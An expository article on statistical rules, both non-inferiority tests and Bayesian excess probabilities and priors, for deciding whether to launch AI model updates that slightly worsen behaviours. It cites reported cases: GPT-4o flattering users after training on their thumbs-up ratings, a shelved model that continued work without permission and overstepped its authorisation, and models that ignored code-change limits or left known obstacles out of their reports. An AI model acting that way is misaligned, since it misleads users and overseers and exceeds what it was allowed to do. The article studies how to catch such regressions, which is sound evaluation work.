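# Bayesian decision rules for accepting small behavioral regressions in AI updates

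## The launch decision and the non-inferiority test

Developers of AI systems often replace their models, and a new version that is better in most respects may be slightly worse in one. It may flatter users a little more, or state falsehoods as fact a little more often. The developer then has to decide whether the worsening is small enough to accept. The usual statistical tool is the non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an established one. An alternative is a Bayesian decision rule, under which the developer uses the test data and earlier experience to estimate the probability of an unacceptable worsening, and launches if that probability, or the expected harm from such a worsening, is low enough.

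### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the checks made before the launch. Staff ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test prompts, on mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality. They also ran safety evaluations, mostly about harm by malicious users, and a bad result on these could block a launch. OpenAI was also developing evaluations of hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch. Experienced staff spent time talking with the model. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing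 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

No part of this process tracked sycophancy. The offline results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. The company had no metric for these concerns and based its decision on the offline and A/B results. It later described this as the wrong call.

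Another reason to distrust the A/B result is that the test scored the model partly on users' thumbs ratings, which the update had added to training as an extra reward signal. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to get them in a test too, whether or not its answers have improved. In its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had already blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback.

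The problem was clear to OpenAI by Sunday 27 April. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before any conversation), and on Monday it began a full rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It then committed to adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process, treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, and blocking launches on proxy measurements or qualitative signals even when the A/B results looked good. By September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI was also describing an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before the company's own staff use it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short on "staying within scope and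 authorization" and on telling users what work it had done.

Willison (2025), in a blog note that reuses OpenAI's title, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, argues that the biggest mistake of April 2025 was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. That is fair, but testers will often feel that something is slightly off, and a developer that held back every such model would release very little. The 2025 commitments make behavior a reason to block a launch without specifying how much worse it must get to justify blocking one.

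### Why a limit of zero does not work

Explaining the problem with the simplest rule, which allows no worsening at all, requires some terms. The *incumbent* is the model version in use, and the *candidate* is the updated version that may replace it. A *behavior rate* is the share of responses that show a given unwanted behavior. The *regression*, written d, is the candidate's behavior rate minus the incumbent's, in percentage points, so a positive d means the candidate is worse. (This is unrelated to the statistical technique of the same name.) The *tolerance* is the largest regression the developer is willing to accept.

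Each of these depends on choices that are easy to overlook. For example, whether an update made things worse can depend on which earlier version is treated as the incumbent. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 Instant regressed slightly on its offline mental health evaluations relative to the October version of GPT-5 Instant, but did better than the August version.

A behavior rate depends on the prompts and the grading method. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports two very different figures for harassment. On a benchmark of deliberately difficult conversations, 17.8% of GPT-5.5's responses failed. On a sample resembling ordinary traffic, the estimated rate was about 0.056% of conversation turns. A tolerance of 2 percentage points would be modest for the first set and far too lax for the second. Hallucination rates also depend on whether claims or whole responses are counted. GPT-5.5's individual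 claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because each response contained more claims.

In a hypothetical example, a developer runs 1,000 prompts through each version and counts sycophantic responses. The incumbent gives 80 and the candidate gives 95, so the behavior rates are 8.0% and 9.5%. The observed regression is 1.5 percentage points, and the developer has set a tolerance of 2 points.

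The observed regression is an estimate of the true regression, which is the difference the developer would measure with an unlimited number of prompts. If both versions had a true rate of 8% and each were run on 1,000 prompts, the two counts would rarely match. The candidate would have the higher count just under half the time, and in roughly one comparison in nine it would look worse by 1.5 percentage points or more. Running more prompts makes the typical gap smaller, but an unchanged candidate still looks worse about half the time. If ten behaviors are all unchanged and measured independently, the chance that the candidate looks worse on none of them is below 1 in 500. A developer who insisted on no observed worsening anywhere would therefore reject almost every update, including those that changed nothing.

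Real updates often improve some behaviors and worsen others. In the GPT-5.5 card's comparison on nine categories of disallowed content, GPT-5.5 scored better than GPT-5.4 Thinking on three and worse on six. Three of the four health scores in the same card rose by between 2.4 and 3.7 points, while the fourth fell by 0.7, which OpenAI called flat. On the company's internal coding work, GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned across several categories, nearly always at low severity. One of the significant increases was in ignoring users' limits on what code it could change. In a separate test, it was better than earlier versions at not accidentally destroying users' data.

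Sometimes the gain and the loss have the same source. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the shelved model had improved on "model laziness", the habit of putting in less effort when a task gets hard, but it sometimes continued with a project without asking permission. A model that persists more has more opportunities to overstep. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off. OpenAI decided not to launch that model, but it did launch its next one, GPT-6.2 Astra, despite a related regression. According to its system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performs much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but is more likely to leave out known obstacles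 when it reports on its work. Launching it may well have been reasonable, but it means that OpenAI accepted some regression in honest reporting and so applied a tolerance above zero, whether or not anyone had written down a figure.

### The test on the example

The non-inferiority test applies the developer's tolerance, called the "margin" in the literature on the test, to noisy data. The developer starts by assuming that the candidate is unacceptable, with a true regression of 2 points or more, and accepts it only if the test rejects that assumption at a stated error rate, here 5%.

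The calculation needs the standard error, which measures how far an observed regression typically lands from the true one through chance alone. For two independent samples it is

√(0.080 × 0.920 / 1,000 + 0.095 × 0.905 / 1,000) = 0.0126, or 1.26 points.

(If both versions answered the same 1,000 prompts, an analysis of the paired responses would usually give a somewhat smaller figure. The example assumes separate samples.) The developer then adds 1.645 standard errors to the observed regression, 1.645 being the multiplier that leaves 5% of a bell curve in its upper tail:

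1.5 + 1.645 × 1.26 = 3.6 points.

This is the one-sided 95% upper bound. If the developer repeated the exercise many times, a bound computed this way would fall below the true regression in about 5% of the repetitions. The candidate passes if the bound is below the tolerance. Here the bound is 3.6 and the tolerance is 2, so the candidate does not pass.

The candidate fails this test because 1,000 prompts per version are too few to rule out a true regression well outside the tolerance. The best single estimate of the regression, 1.5 points, is within the tolerance, so the failure does not show that the candidate is too sycophantic.

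They leave so much room that the test is stricter here than the 2-point tolerance suggests. If the incumbent gives 80 sycophantic responses, a candidate that also gives 80 would just pass, with an upper bound of 1.996 points, and one that gives 81 would fail. The developer meant to allow a regression of 2 points, but the test allows no observed regression at all, so even a candidate identical to the incumbent would fail about half the time.

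### Why "no significant worsening" is a weaker finding

Many reports on model updates state instead that a regression was "not statistically significant". The test behind this statement starts from the opposite assumption to a non-inferiority test, although the two results sound alike. The developer assumes that the candidate is no worse than the incumbent, and rejects that assumption only if the data contradict it strongly enough.

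In the example, the observed regression is 1.5 / 1.26 = 1.19 standard errors above zero, below the 1.645 required for significance at the one-sided 5% level. The developer could truthfully write that the candidate showed no significant worsening in sycophancy, even though the same data are compatible with a worsening of 3.6 points.

The problem gets worse as the test gets smaller. Suppose the developer had run only 200 prompts per version and found 16 sycophantic responses from the incumbent and 24 from the candidate, an observed regression of 4 points, or twice the tolerance. The standard error is then 2.99 points and the ratio is 1.34, so the worsening is still "not significant", even though the upper bound rises to 8.9 points. Relying on the absence of significance gives developers a bad incentive to run small evaluations, because a worse candidate is more likely to pass them. A non-inferiority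 test avoids this because a small sample makes it harder for the candidate to pass.

In the GPT-5.5 card, for example, OpenAI states that the model performs "on par" with GPT-5.4 Thinking on disallowed content and that the regressions in most categories are not statistically significant. In the accompanying table, the scores for extremism and hate each fall from 1.000 to 0.925, a regression of 7.5 points. OpenAI traced the hate regression to translation requests that did not violate its policies, and a significance test cannot replace that kind of follow-up. The two models may be on par, but a lack of statistical significance does not establish this, and the table gives neither sample sizes nor intervals, so readers cannot tell how large a regression the data rule out in any category.

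### What the test leaves out

The non-inferiority test is therefore the better of the two. The developer fixes the tolerance and the error rate in advance, and so cannot easily argue with the result afterwards. But the calculation uses only the two counts, the two sample sizes, the tolerance and the error rate. The verdict would be the same whether the developer's past updates had all moved sycophancy by less than a point or had regularly moved it by five, and whether the candidate fixed a serious fault elsewhere or brought no benefit.

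A Bayesian rule uses both kinds of information. The *prior* is a probability distribution over the size of the regression before the developer takes the evaluation data into account, ideally based on past updates. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give the *posterior*, which is the updated distribution. The *loss* measures how bad each action (launching the candidate, holding it back, or testing further) would be for each possible size of the true regression.

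In April 2025, the developer could have made some use of the testers' doubts by choosing a prior that gave a large regression a higher probability than usual. How much higher would have been a matter of judgment, which is the standing objection to the method, because a developer eager to launch can choose a prior that favors launching. No prior would have made up for the missing sycophancy evaluation.

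The candidate in the example fails the non-inferiority test even though its observed regression is within the tolerance, so the choice of rule could matter. The question is when a reasonable prior and an honest estimate of the losses would change the launch decision, whether by approving a candidate that fails the test or by holding back one that passes.

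## Computing the probability that a regression exceeds the tolerance

The simplest Bayesian launch rule uses only the *excess probability*, which is the posterior probability that the true regression is larger than the tolerance. The developer launches the candidate if this probability is below a *cut-off*, and otherwise holds it back or tests further. Medical statisticians already use an equivalent quantity. *A Bayesian non-inferiority test for two independent binomial proportions* (Kawasaki and Miyaoka, 2013) proposed an index for drug trials, defined as the posterior probability that the new treatment's success rate is higher than the old one's minus a margin. If a response without sycophancy counts as a success and the margin equals the tolerance, this index is one minus the excess probability.

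### The calculation on the example

The developer starts with a prior for each version's behavior rate, usually a beta distribution. Beta distributions are a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, a and b. Beta(1, 1) is flat, giving every rate the same probability density. Raising a moves the curve toward high rates, raising b moves it toward low ones, and raising both makes it narrower.

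Beta priors are convenient because updating them takes only addition. A developer who starts with Beta(a, b) and then finds k sycophantic responses among n has the posterior Beta(a + k, b + n − k). With flat priors, the example's counts of 80 and 95 in 1,000 give these posteriors:

- incumbent: Beta(1 + 80, 1 + 920) = Beta(81, 921)
- candidate: Beta(1 + 95, 1 + 905) = Beta(96, 906)

The regression is the difference between these two uncertain rates, and its distribution has no simple formula. The standard solution is simulation, which *Bayesian Equivalence Testing and Meta-Analysis in Two-Arm Trials with Binary Data* applies to clinical trials. A computer draws one rate at random from the candidate's posterior and one from the incumbent's, subtracts the second from the first, and repeats this many times. One pair of draws might be 9.9% and 7.6%, a regression of 2.3 points, which exceeds the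 tolerance of 2. Another might be 9.1% and 8.4%, a regression of only 0.7 points. The share of pairs with a regression above 2 points is the excess probability.

In the example, the probability that the regression exceeds the tolerance is 34.5%. With 100,000 draws, the simulation error is about 0.15 percentage points. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) includes a few lines of code for the same procedure with 2,000 draws, which would leave an error of about 1.1 points here. More draws take almost no extra compute, so there is little reason to stop at 2,000 when the result is close to a cut-off.

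The same draws give the excess probability for any other tolerance. There is an 88% probability that the candidate is worse at all, 65% that it is worse by more than 1 point, and 12% that it is worse by more than 3. *Practical approaches to Bayesian sample size determination in non-inferiority trials* recommends reporting several such figures when investigators cannot agree on a margin. *A Bayesian non-inferiority approach using experts' margin elicitation* presents a method for monitoring adverse events in trials that instead gives the tolerance a probability distribution based on experts' opinions and averages over it. If half of a developer's staff favored a tolerance of 1 point and half favored 3, the average would be about 38.5%. Reporting only that average would hide the fact that half the staff put the probability of an unacceptable regression at 65% and the other half put it at 12%.

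### Why the result matches the non-inferiority test

The non-inferiority test on the same data gives almost the same number. Its p-value, the probability of observing a regression of 1.5 points or less if the true regression were exactly 2 points, is 34.6%. The test accepts a candidate only if the p-value is below 5%.

The match follows from the symmetry of the bell curve. To get the p-value, the developer centers a curve on the tolerance, 2, with a standard error of 1.26, and measures the area below the observed 1.5. To get the excess probability, the developer centers a curve of nearly the same width on the observed 1.5 and measures the area above 2. The distance is half a point in both cases, so the areas are equal:

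- p-value ≈ Φ((1.5 − 2) / 1.26) = Φ(−0.40)
- excess probability ≈ 1 − Φ((2 − 1.5) / 1.26) = Φ(−0.40)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

Shi and Yin (2018), in *P-value*, derive this result for two proportions and a margin of zero. With a large sample, each rate's posterior is close to a normal distribution centered on the observed rate, with the same variance that the ordinary test uses. They also simulated counts for samples of 20, 50, 100 and 500 per group. The posterior probability and the p-value were close at every sample size, and the gaps shrank as the samples grew. Replacing zero with a tolerance of 2 points changes only the comparison point. *Demystify Lindley's Paradox by Interpreting P-value as Posterior Probability* (2020) starts from a normal prior on the difference and shows that the posterior probability approaches the one-sided p-value as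 the prior gets wider.

With flat priors and a 5% cut-off, the Bayesian rule can therefore disagree with the non-inferiority test only in borderline cases. For example, the candidate with 80 sycophantic responses passes the test with a p-value of 4.96% but fails the Bayesian rule because its excess probability is 5.01%.

Statisticians draw different conclusions from this. Shi and Yin use it to defend the p-value, which they say has a clear Bayesian meaning. In *Time for a Change*, Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016) found that their Bayesian test for comparing classifiers was "numerically equivalent" to a standard t-test under a suitable prior, but they argue that researchers should switch anyway because a posterior probability is what they want to know. As evidence, they report that of 341 comparisons in which the t-test found no significant difference, only 74 had more than a 95% probability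 that the two classifiers were within 1 percentage point of each other. But the extra information comes mostly from the 1-point tolerance, and a conventional equivalence test with the same margin would have given nearly the same results.

The 34.5% figure is the probability of an excessive regression only for someone who believes the prior. Before any data arrive, two flat priors imply a 48% probability that the candidate is worse by more than 2 points, and only a 4% probability that the two rates are within 2 points of each other. A developer whose updates usually change the sycophancy rate by a point or two would not believe this, and a prior based on those updates would give a different answer.

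### When both versions answer the same prompts

The calculation so far assumes separate samples, but developers often run both versions on the same prompts. Suppose the counts in the example came from a single set of 1,000 prompts, with these results:

| Result | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Both versions sycophantic | 50 |
| Only the candidate sycophantic (newly sycophantic) | 45 |
| Only the incumbent sycophantic (newly fixed) | 30 |
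| Neither sycophantic | 875 |

The totals are still 80 and 95, and the observed regression is still (45 − 30) / 1,000 = 1.5 points. The standard error is now

√(45 + 30 − 15² / 1,000) / 1,000 = 0.0086, or 0.86 points,

compared with 1.26 for separate samples. It is smaller because the same prompts tend to cause trouble for both versions. If the versions failed independently, only about 8 prompts would produce sycophancy in both, and here 50 do. Differences in difficulty between prompts largely cancel out. To get the same precision from separate samples, the developer would need about 2,100 prompts per version.

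For the Bayesian version, the developer puts a Dirichlet prior on the shares of all four outcomes. The Dirichlet distribution extends the beta distribution to more than two categories, and a flat prior likewise adds 1 to each count. The developer then draws sets of four shares from the posterior and subtracts the newly fixed share from the newly sycophantic share in each set. The excess probability, the fraction of sets in which this difference exceeds the tolerance, is 28%.

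The candidate still fails at a 5% cut-off, but pairing would have changed the decision if the tolerance had been 3 points, because the probability of a larger regression is 12% with separate samples and 4% with paired ones. The developer needs the result for each prompt to do the paired calculation, since the totals of 80 and 95 are the same in both cases.

Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a paired analysis, but with a different model. They draw possible rates and a possible correlation from the prior, then weight each draw by how well it fits the data. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, reports that a Bayesian paired method for small binary evaluations, apparently this one, deteriorates beyond about 125 items. This is probably because fewer draws from the prior are close to values that fit the data as the data accumulate. Drawing directly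 from the Dirichlet posterior avoids the problem.

### Small evaluations and rare behaviors

The match between the two methods relies on the bell-curve approximation, which can be poor in small evaluations. Bowyer and colleagues tested it by drawing 100 true success rates and simulating 200 datasets for each, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. At 100 questions, the bell-curve method's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bayesian intervals with a flat beta prior came much closer to 95%. The main comparison favors the Bayesian method because the true rates came from the same flat distribution as its prior, but in further simulations with other distributions it still generally did no worse than the bell-curve method.

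The approximation is worst when the sample contains no bad responses. Suppose each version answers 30 prompts and neither gives a sycophantic response. The estimated standard error is zero, so the upper bound on the regression is also zero, and the candidate passes the simple non-inferiority test at any positive tolerance. The beta calculation gives a 26% probability that the regression exceeds 2 points, which is much more sensible for a sample of 30 prompts. A non-inferiority test does not have to use this approximation. Bowyer and colleagues point to conventional intervals that work better for small samples, though they note that these are harder to implement and missing from standard software libraries.

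The beta calculation can also be unreliable for rare behaviors. *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024) gives the rule of thumb that the prior can strongly influence the result when the true rate is around 1/n or smaller, where n is the number of observations. Suppose the developer also tracks a dangerous behavior that the incumbent showed in 10 of 100,000 responses, a rate of 0.01%. The candidate has answered 1,000 prompts without showing it, and the tolerance is 0.05 percentage points. With flat priors, the candidate's expected rate is about 0.1%, nine times the incumbent's, and the probability that the regression exceeds the tolerance is 54%, even though the candidate has never shown the behavior.

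Beta(1, 1) produces this result because it is equivalent to having already seen one failure and one success. The imaginary failure has little effect when added to 80 real ones, but a large effect when there are no real ones. *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) shows that other priors statisticians call non-informative are each flat on a different scale. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), is flat after an arcsine transformation of the rate, and it lowers the excess probability in this case to 27%. The Haldane prior, the limit as both parameters approach zero, is flat on the log-odds scale. It puts all the candidate's probability at a rate of zero and gives an excess probability of 0%.

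So three supposedly neutral priors give 54%, 27% and 0% from the same data. In the sycophancy example, where the rates are far above 1/n, replacing the flat prior with the Jeffreys prior changes the result by less than a tenth of a percentage point. *Bayesian Benchmark Dose Analysis* (2014), a toxicology paper, argues against using either prior for background rates known to be small, and adds that some historical data will often exist. A developer with an incumbent in use will often have such data too. For rare behaviors, the choice is between a prior that reflects these data and a much larger evaluation.

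### AgentAssay: pass, fail or inconclusive

Two recent systems for testing AI updates use the excess probability. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes one of them, a framework for testing AI agents, which are programs in which a language model uses tools over several steps. The framework defines a regression as a drop in the pass rate, but the calculation is the same. It computes a beta posterior for each version's pass rate, then the probability that the new rate is lower than the old one by more than a tolerance. The candidate fails if this probability is above 1 − α and passes if it is below β. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

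With α = 5% and β = 10%, values that Bhardwaj uses in a worked example, a candidate passes if the probability that its regression exceeds the tolerance is below 10% and fails if it is above 95%. The sycophancy example is inconclusive, with a probability of 34.5%, or 28% with paired prompts. If the incumbent gives 80 sycophantic responses in 1,000, a candidate tested on a separate sample passes with 84 or fewer and fails with 123 or more. Counts from 85 to 122 are inconclusive, a wide range because 1,000 prompts provide little evidence when the tolerance is 2 points.

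Elsewhere in the framework, β is the largest acceptable chance of passing an agent that falls short of the standard. With a flat prior, the Bayesian rule stays roughly within that limit because it matches the non-inferiority test, and a candidate whose true regression equals the tolerance would pass about 10% of the time. With an informative prior, which Bhardwaj also allows, the rule is not guaranteed to stay within the limit.

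AgentAssay also has a conventional verdict, which passes a candidate if the worsening is not statistically significant and the test was large enough to detect a regression the size of the tolerance. The second condition guards against passing a bad candidate because the evaluation was too small. In the example, the test would need about 3,500 prompts per version, so the verdict with 1,000 is again "inconclusive". At exactly the required sample size, the conventional and flat-prior Bayesian verdicts pass nearly the same candidates.

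### AGO: review at 50%, block at 80%

*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that an Italian IT consulting firm uses to decide whether clients' AI systems are ready for release. The clients' systems look up documents and base their answers on them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. AGO compares pass rates using a default tolerance of 3 percentage points and flat Beta(1, 1) priors. It divides the test cases into categories, computes a posterior for each and combines the posteriors in a weighted average. If the probability that the regression exceeds the tolerance is 80% or more, AGO blocks the candidate. If it is at least 50% but below 80%, AGO sends the candidate to a person for review, and if it is below 50%, AGO promotes the candidate. These cut-offs apply only to the statistical part of the system, which cannot override other grounds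 for blocking, such as leaked personal data.

Zeloni and colleagues used simulations to test the effect of these cut-offs, which are far looser than 5%. They generated evaluations of 20, 30, 50, 100 and 200 cases, with 50% general, 30% domain-specific and 20% critical. The baseline's true pass rates were 90%, 85% and 80%, respectively. In the three scenarios, the candidate's true rates were 5 points lower, the same, or 5 points higher in every category. They ran 1,000 replicates for each combination of size and scenario, drawing the baseline and candidate results independently. They estimated each excess probability from 121 posterior draws.

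The simulation study compared three rules on the same data. A "naive" gate promoted the candidate if its observed pass rate was no more than 3 points below the baseline's. AGO's balanced profile used the default cut-offs of 50% and 80%, and its stricter decision-grade profile lowered the review cut-off to 40%. The table gives results for the naive gate and the decision-grade profile as percentages of replicates. The last column gives the average excess probability.

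| True change | Cases | Naive gate promotes | AGO promotes | AGO reviews | AGO blocks | Average excess probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points worse | 20 | 41.8 | 33.0 | 47.3 | 19.7 | 53.2 |
| | 30 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 41.3 | 23.6 | 53.8 |
| | 50 | 38.1 | 34.5 | 40.8 | 24.7 | 54.6 |
| | 100 | 38.4 | 29.9 | 42.5 | 27.6 | 57.1 |
| | 200 | 29.3 | 22.2 | 41.6 | 36.2 | 63.8 |
| None | 20 | 59.7 | 51.4 | 38.3 | 10.3 | 41.9 |
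| | 30 | 56.3 | 52.7 | 38.1 | 9.2 | 40.8 |
| | 50 | 67.9 | 60.7 | 31.7 | 7.6 | 35.6 |
| | 100 | 76.6 | 70.0 | 25.2 | 4.8 | 28.6 |
| | 200 | 82.1 | 76.2 | 21.1 | 2.7 | 24.9 |
| 5 points better | 20 | 76.7 | 71.5 | 24.4 | 4.1 | 29.7 |
| | 30 | 82.3 | 78.9 | 19.6 | 1.5 | 24.5 |
| | 50 | 89.7 | 85.1 | 13.5 | 1.4 | 17.6 |
| | 100 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 8.1 |
| | 200 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 2.8 |

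The decision-grade profile promotes fewer regressed candidates than the naive gate at every evaluation size, but it still promotes between 22% and 35% of them. The balanced profile does no better than the naive gate overall. It promotes 29.8% to 43.9% of regressed candidates, depending on evaluation size, compared with 29.3% to 41.8% for the naive gate. Zeloni and colleagues report these results and attribute the decision-grade profile's advantage to its lower review cut-off.

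The balanced profile performs like the naive gate because the two rules are almost the same. With a flat prior and a roughly symmetric posterior, about half of the posterior lies above the observed regression. The excess probability is therefore under 50% whenever the observed regression is under the tolerance, which is also when the naive gate promotes a candidate. The posterior's width is the main thing a Bayesian calculation adds to the point estimate, but it has almost no effect on a decision made at a 50% threshold. A candidate whose true regression equaled the 3-point tolerance would be promoted about half the time, however many cases the developer ran.

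At a 40% cut-off, the same candidate would be promoted about 40% of the time. Zeloni and colleagues had a reason to be lenient, though, because even with 200 cases per version, the standard error in their simulation is about 3.6 points, larger than the tolerance. By a normal approximation, a 5% cut-off with 200 cases per version would promote only about 1% of the regressed candidates, but also only about 22% of the unchanged ones, compared with 76% under the decision-grade profile. A consulting firm with a few hundred test cases could hardly work with a cut-off that strict. Whether 40% is the right compromise depends on the losses from a bad release and from an unnecessary review, which the simulation does not include.

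Using 121 draws is harder to justify. Near the 50% cut-off, the simulation error is about 4.5 percentage points, so simulation noise alone would send a candidate with a true excess probability of 45% to review about 13% of the time. AGO fixes and records its random seeds, which makes each decision reproducible but not more accurate.

AGO also treats the two versions' results as independent, even when both have answered the same questions. This overstates the uncertainty and moves the excess probability toward 50%, which makes the gate stricter if the observed regression is below the tolerance and more lenient if it is above. Zeloni and colleagues call the assumption conservative because it pushes the gate toward review and blocking, but it does so only in the first case.

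The sycophancy example, with its tolerance of 2 points, shows both effects. At an observed regression of 1.5 points, treating the paired results as independent raises the excess probability from 28% to 35%, which is conservative. If the candidate had 60 newly sycophantic prompts instead of 45, the observed regression would be 3 points. The paired calculation would then give about 85%, enough for AGO to block the candidate, while treating the results as independent would give about 78% and send it to review. Assuming independence is unlikely to turn a block into a promotion, because it leaves the probability on the same side of 50%, but it can turn a block into a review. The simulation could not have shown this because it drew the two versions' results independently. Zeloni and colleagues list a paired comparison as future work.

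These calculations also assume that the grading is correct, but AGO, like many evaluation systems, uses a language model as a judge. When Zeloni and colleagues tested two judges on 1,200 answers each, the better one, GPT-4o, scored a well-grounded answer higher than a poorly grounded one about 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The rate ranged from 62% to 88% across individual datasets. AGO therefore requires a comparison with human labels before a judge's scores can affect decisions, and Arawjo warns against running statistical tests on uncorrected judge scores.

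Such errors can matter more than the choice between a p-value and a posterior. Suppose the judge in the sycophancy example catches 80% of sycophantic responses and wrongly flags 5% of the others, and that these rates are the same for both versions. Observed rates of 8% and 9.5% would then correspond to true rates of 4% and 6%. The best estimate of the regression becomes 2 points, which is exactly the tolerance, and the probability that the regression exceeds the tolerance rises from 35% to about 50%.

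## Building a prior from past updates

A developer that has updated its model several times can replace the flat prior with one based on how far those updates moved the sycophancy rate. Statisticians call estimating a prior from such data *empirical Bayes*.

### The normal model and shrinkage

The standard model has two levels. Each past update has a true regression, which comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The developer never sees the true regression, only an observed one that differs from it by sampling error:

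- true regression: d ~ N(μ, τ²)
- observed regression: y ~ N(d, s²)

N(m, v) is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, and s is the standard error of the evaluation. The mean μ is the average effect of an update on the behavior, and τ measures how much that effect varies between updates.

If the candidate comes from the same distribution, N(μ, τ²) can serve as its prior. Li (2025), in *Learning Across Experiments and Time*, gives the resulting estimate in the form used for A/B tests:

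posterior mean = B × y + (1 − B) × μ, where B = τ² / (τ² + s²).

The posterior standard deviation is √B × s. The pull of the estimate toward μ, called shrinkage, is strongest when the evaluation is noisy or past updates differed little.

Suppose that μ is 0 and τ is 1 point. In the sycophancy example, y is 1.5 and s is 1.26, so B = 1 / (1 + 1.60) = 0.385. The posterior mean is 0.385 × 1.5 = 0.58 points and the posterior standard deviation is 0.784. The excess probability is then

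1 − Φ((2 − 0.58) / 0.784) = 3.5%,

compared with 35% under the flat prior. At a 5% cut-off, the decision changes from holding the candidate back to launching it.

This prior has as much influence as about 1,600 extra prompts per version on which the two versions did equally well, which is more than the evaluation itself has. It also implies that only 2.3% of updates worsen sycophancy by more than 2 points. A developer with a 5% cut-off could therefore have launched the candidate without testing it, and the evaluation slightly raised the probability that the candidate was more than 2 points worse. The evaluation can still catch an unusual candidate, but the rule would hold a candidate back only if it gave at least 99 sycophantic responses, against the incumbent's 80, whereas the non-inferiority test rejects any candidate with more than 80.

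### Estimating μ and τ

Suppose the developer's last five updates had observed regressions of −2.3, −0.9, 0.2, 0.4 and 2.6 points, each with a standard error of 1.26. They average zero, which fits a μ of 0. Their average square is 2.61, but this overstates the variation between updates, because sampling error alone would produce an average square of about 1.60. The difference, 1.01, is the estimate of τ², so τ is about 1 point.

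With more data, statisticians usually fit the model by maximum likelihood, choosing the values of μ and τ that make the observed record most probable. Li uses a variant called restricted maximum likelihood, which corrects for having estimated μ from the same data. *Empirical Bayes for Compound Adaptive Experiments* (Adusumilli, Gu and Tao, 2026) shows that likelihood fitting amounts to matching the prior to the average of the posteriors it produces. For a normal prior with mean zero, this means the average squared effect must be the same under the prior as under the averaged posteriors.

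Commercial experiments give some support for setting μ to zero. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024) reports that the effects of product changes typically center near zero with a wide spread, and shows this pattern in three Netflix programs. The effects of AI updates may not center near zero, because an update that rewards user approval might tend to increase sycophancy, and one designed to reduce sycophancy should lower it. If past updates had worsened the behavior by half a point on average, the excess probability in the example would be 7.8% instead of 3.5%, and the candidate would fail at a 5% cut-off.

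### How experimenters learn priors

Companies that run many A/B tests have for years built priors from their past tests. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (Deng, Lu and Chen, 2016) describes a method from Microsoft in which a change has a real effect with probability p and otherwise has an effect of exactly zero. Real effects come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation V.

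The difficulty is that nobody knows which past tests had real effects. Deng and colleagues handle this with expectation-maximization, a procedure that starts from a guess at p and V and repeats three steps:

1. Using the current p and V, compute the probability that each past test had a real effect.
2. Set p to the average of these probabilities.
3. Set V² to the average squared observed effect minus the average sampling variance, giving more weight to tests that probably had real effects.

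For example, suppose a developer applies this to the five updates above, starting with p at 50% and V at 2.5 points. The update with an observed regression of 2.6 points gets a 71% probability of having had a real effect, and the one with 0.2 points gets 31%. The developer then uses the average of all five probabilities as the new p and repeats the steps until the values settle.

Deng and colleagues also set a lower bound on V, because real effects with a tiny spread would be indistinguishable from no effect. They recommend twice the typical standard error, which would be about 2.5 points in the example. This bound suits a website on which most changes do nothing, and they put the prior odds of a real effect below 20% for most metrics. The bound suits AI updates less well, because retraining a model probably shifts most of its behaviors at least a little. With a lower bound of 2.5 points,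 the method would describe a record of many modest shifts as a mixture of large shifts and no shifts.

Ng and Imbens (2026), in *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach*, built a prior for supply-chain experiments at Amazon that is closer to the normal model above. It covers several metrics and includes the correlations between them. For τ², they use the variance of the observed effects in past experiments multiplied by a tuning parameter k, rather than estimating it directly. Setting k to 0 assumes that every policy has the same true effect, and setting it to infinity ignores past experiments. They recommend k = 1.

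Ng and Imbens say that k = 1 gives an unbiased estimate of the covariance, but the variance of observed effects includes sampling error as well as real differences. In the five-update example, using k = 1 would give a τ of 1.6 points instead of 1.0, and an excess probability of 14% instead of 3.5%. This at least errs on the side of caution, since it leads to less shrinkage.

In one test across more than 70 real experiments, using the prior raised the rate of statistically significant results by 38%. The intervals therefore moved or narrowed enough to change many verdicts, but a misleading prior could have the same effect, so the increase is little evidence of accuracy.

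The other test used 20 experiments in which Ng and Imbens shuffled the treatment labels at random, so that the true effect was zero. They then compared the mean squared error of the estimates with and without the prior:

| Metric | Without the prior | With the prior (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|
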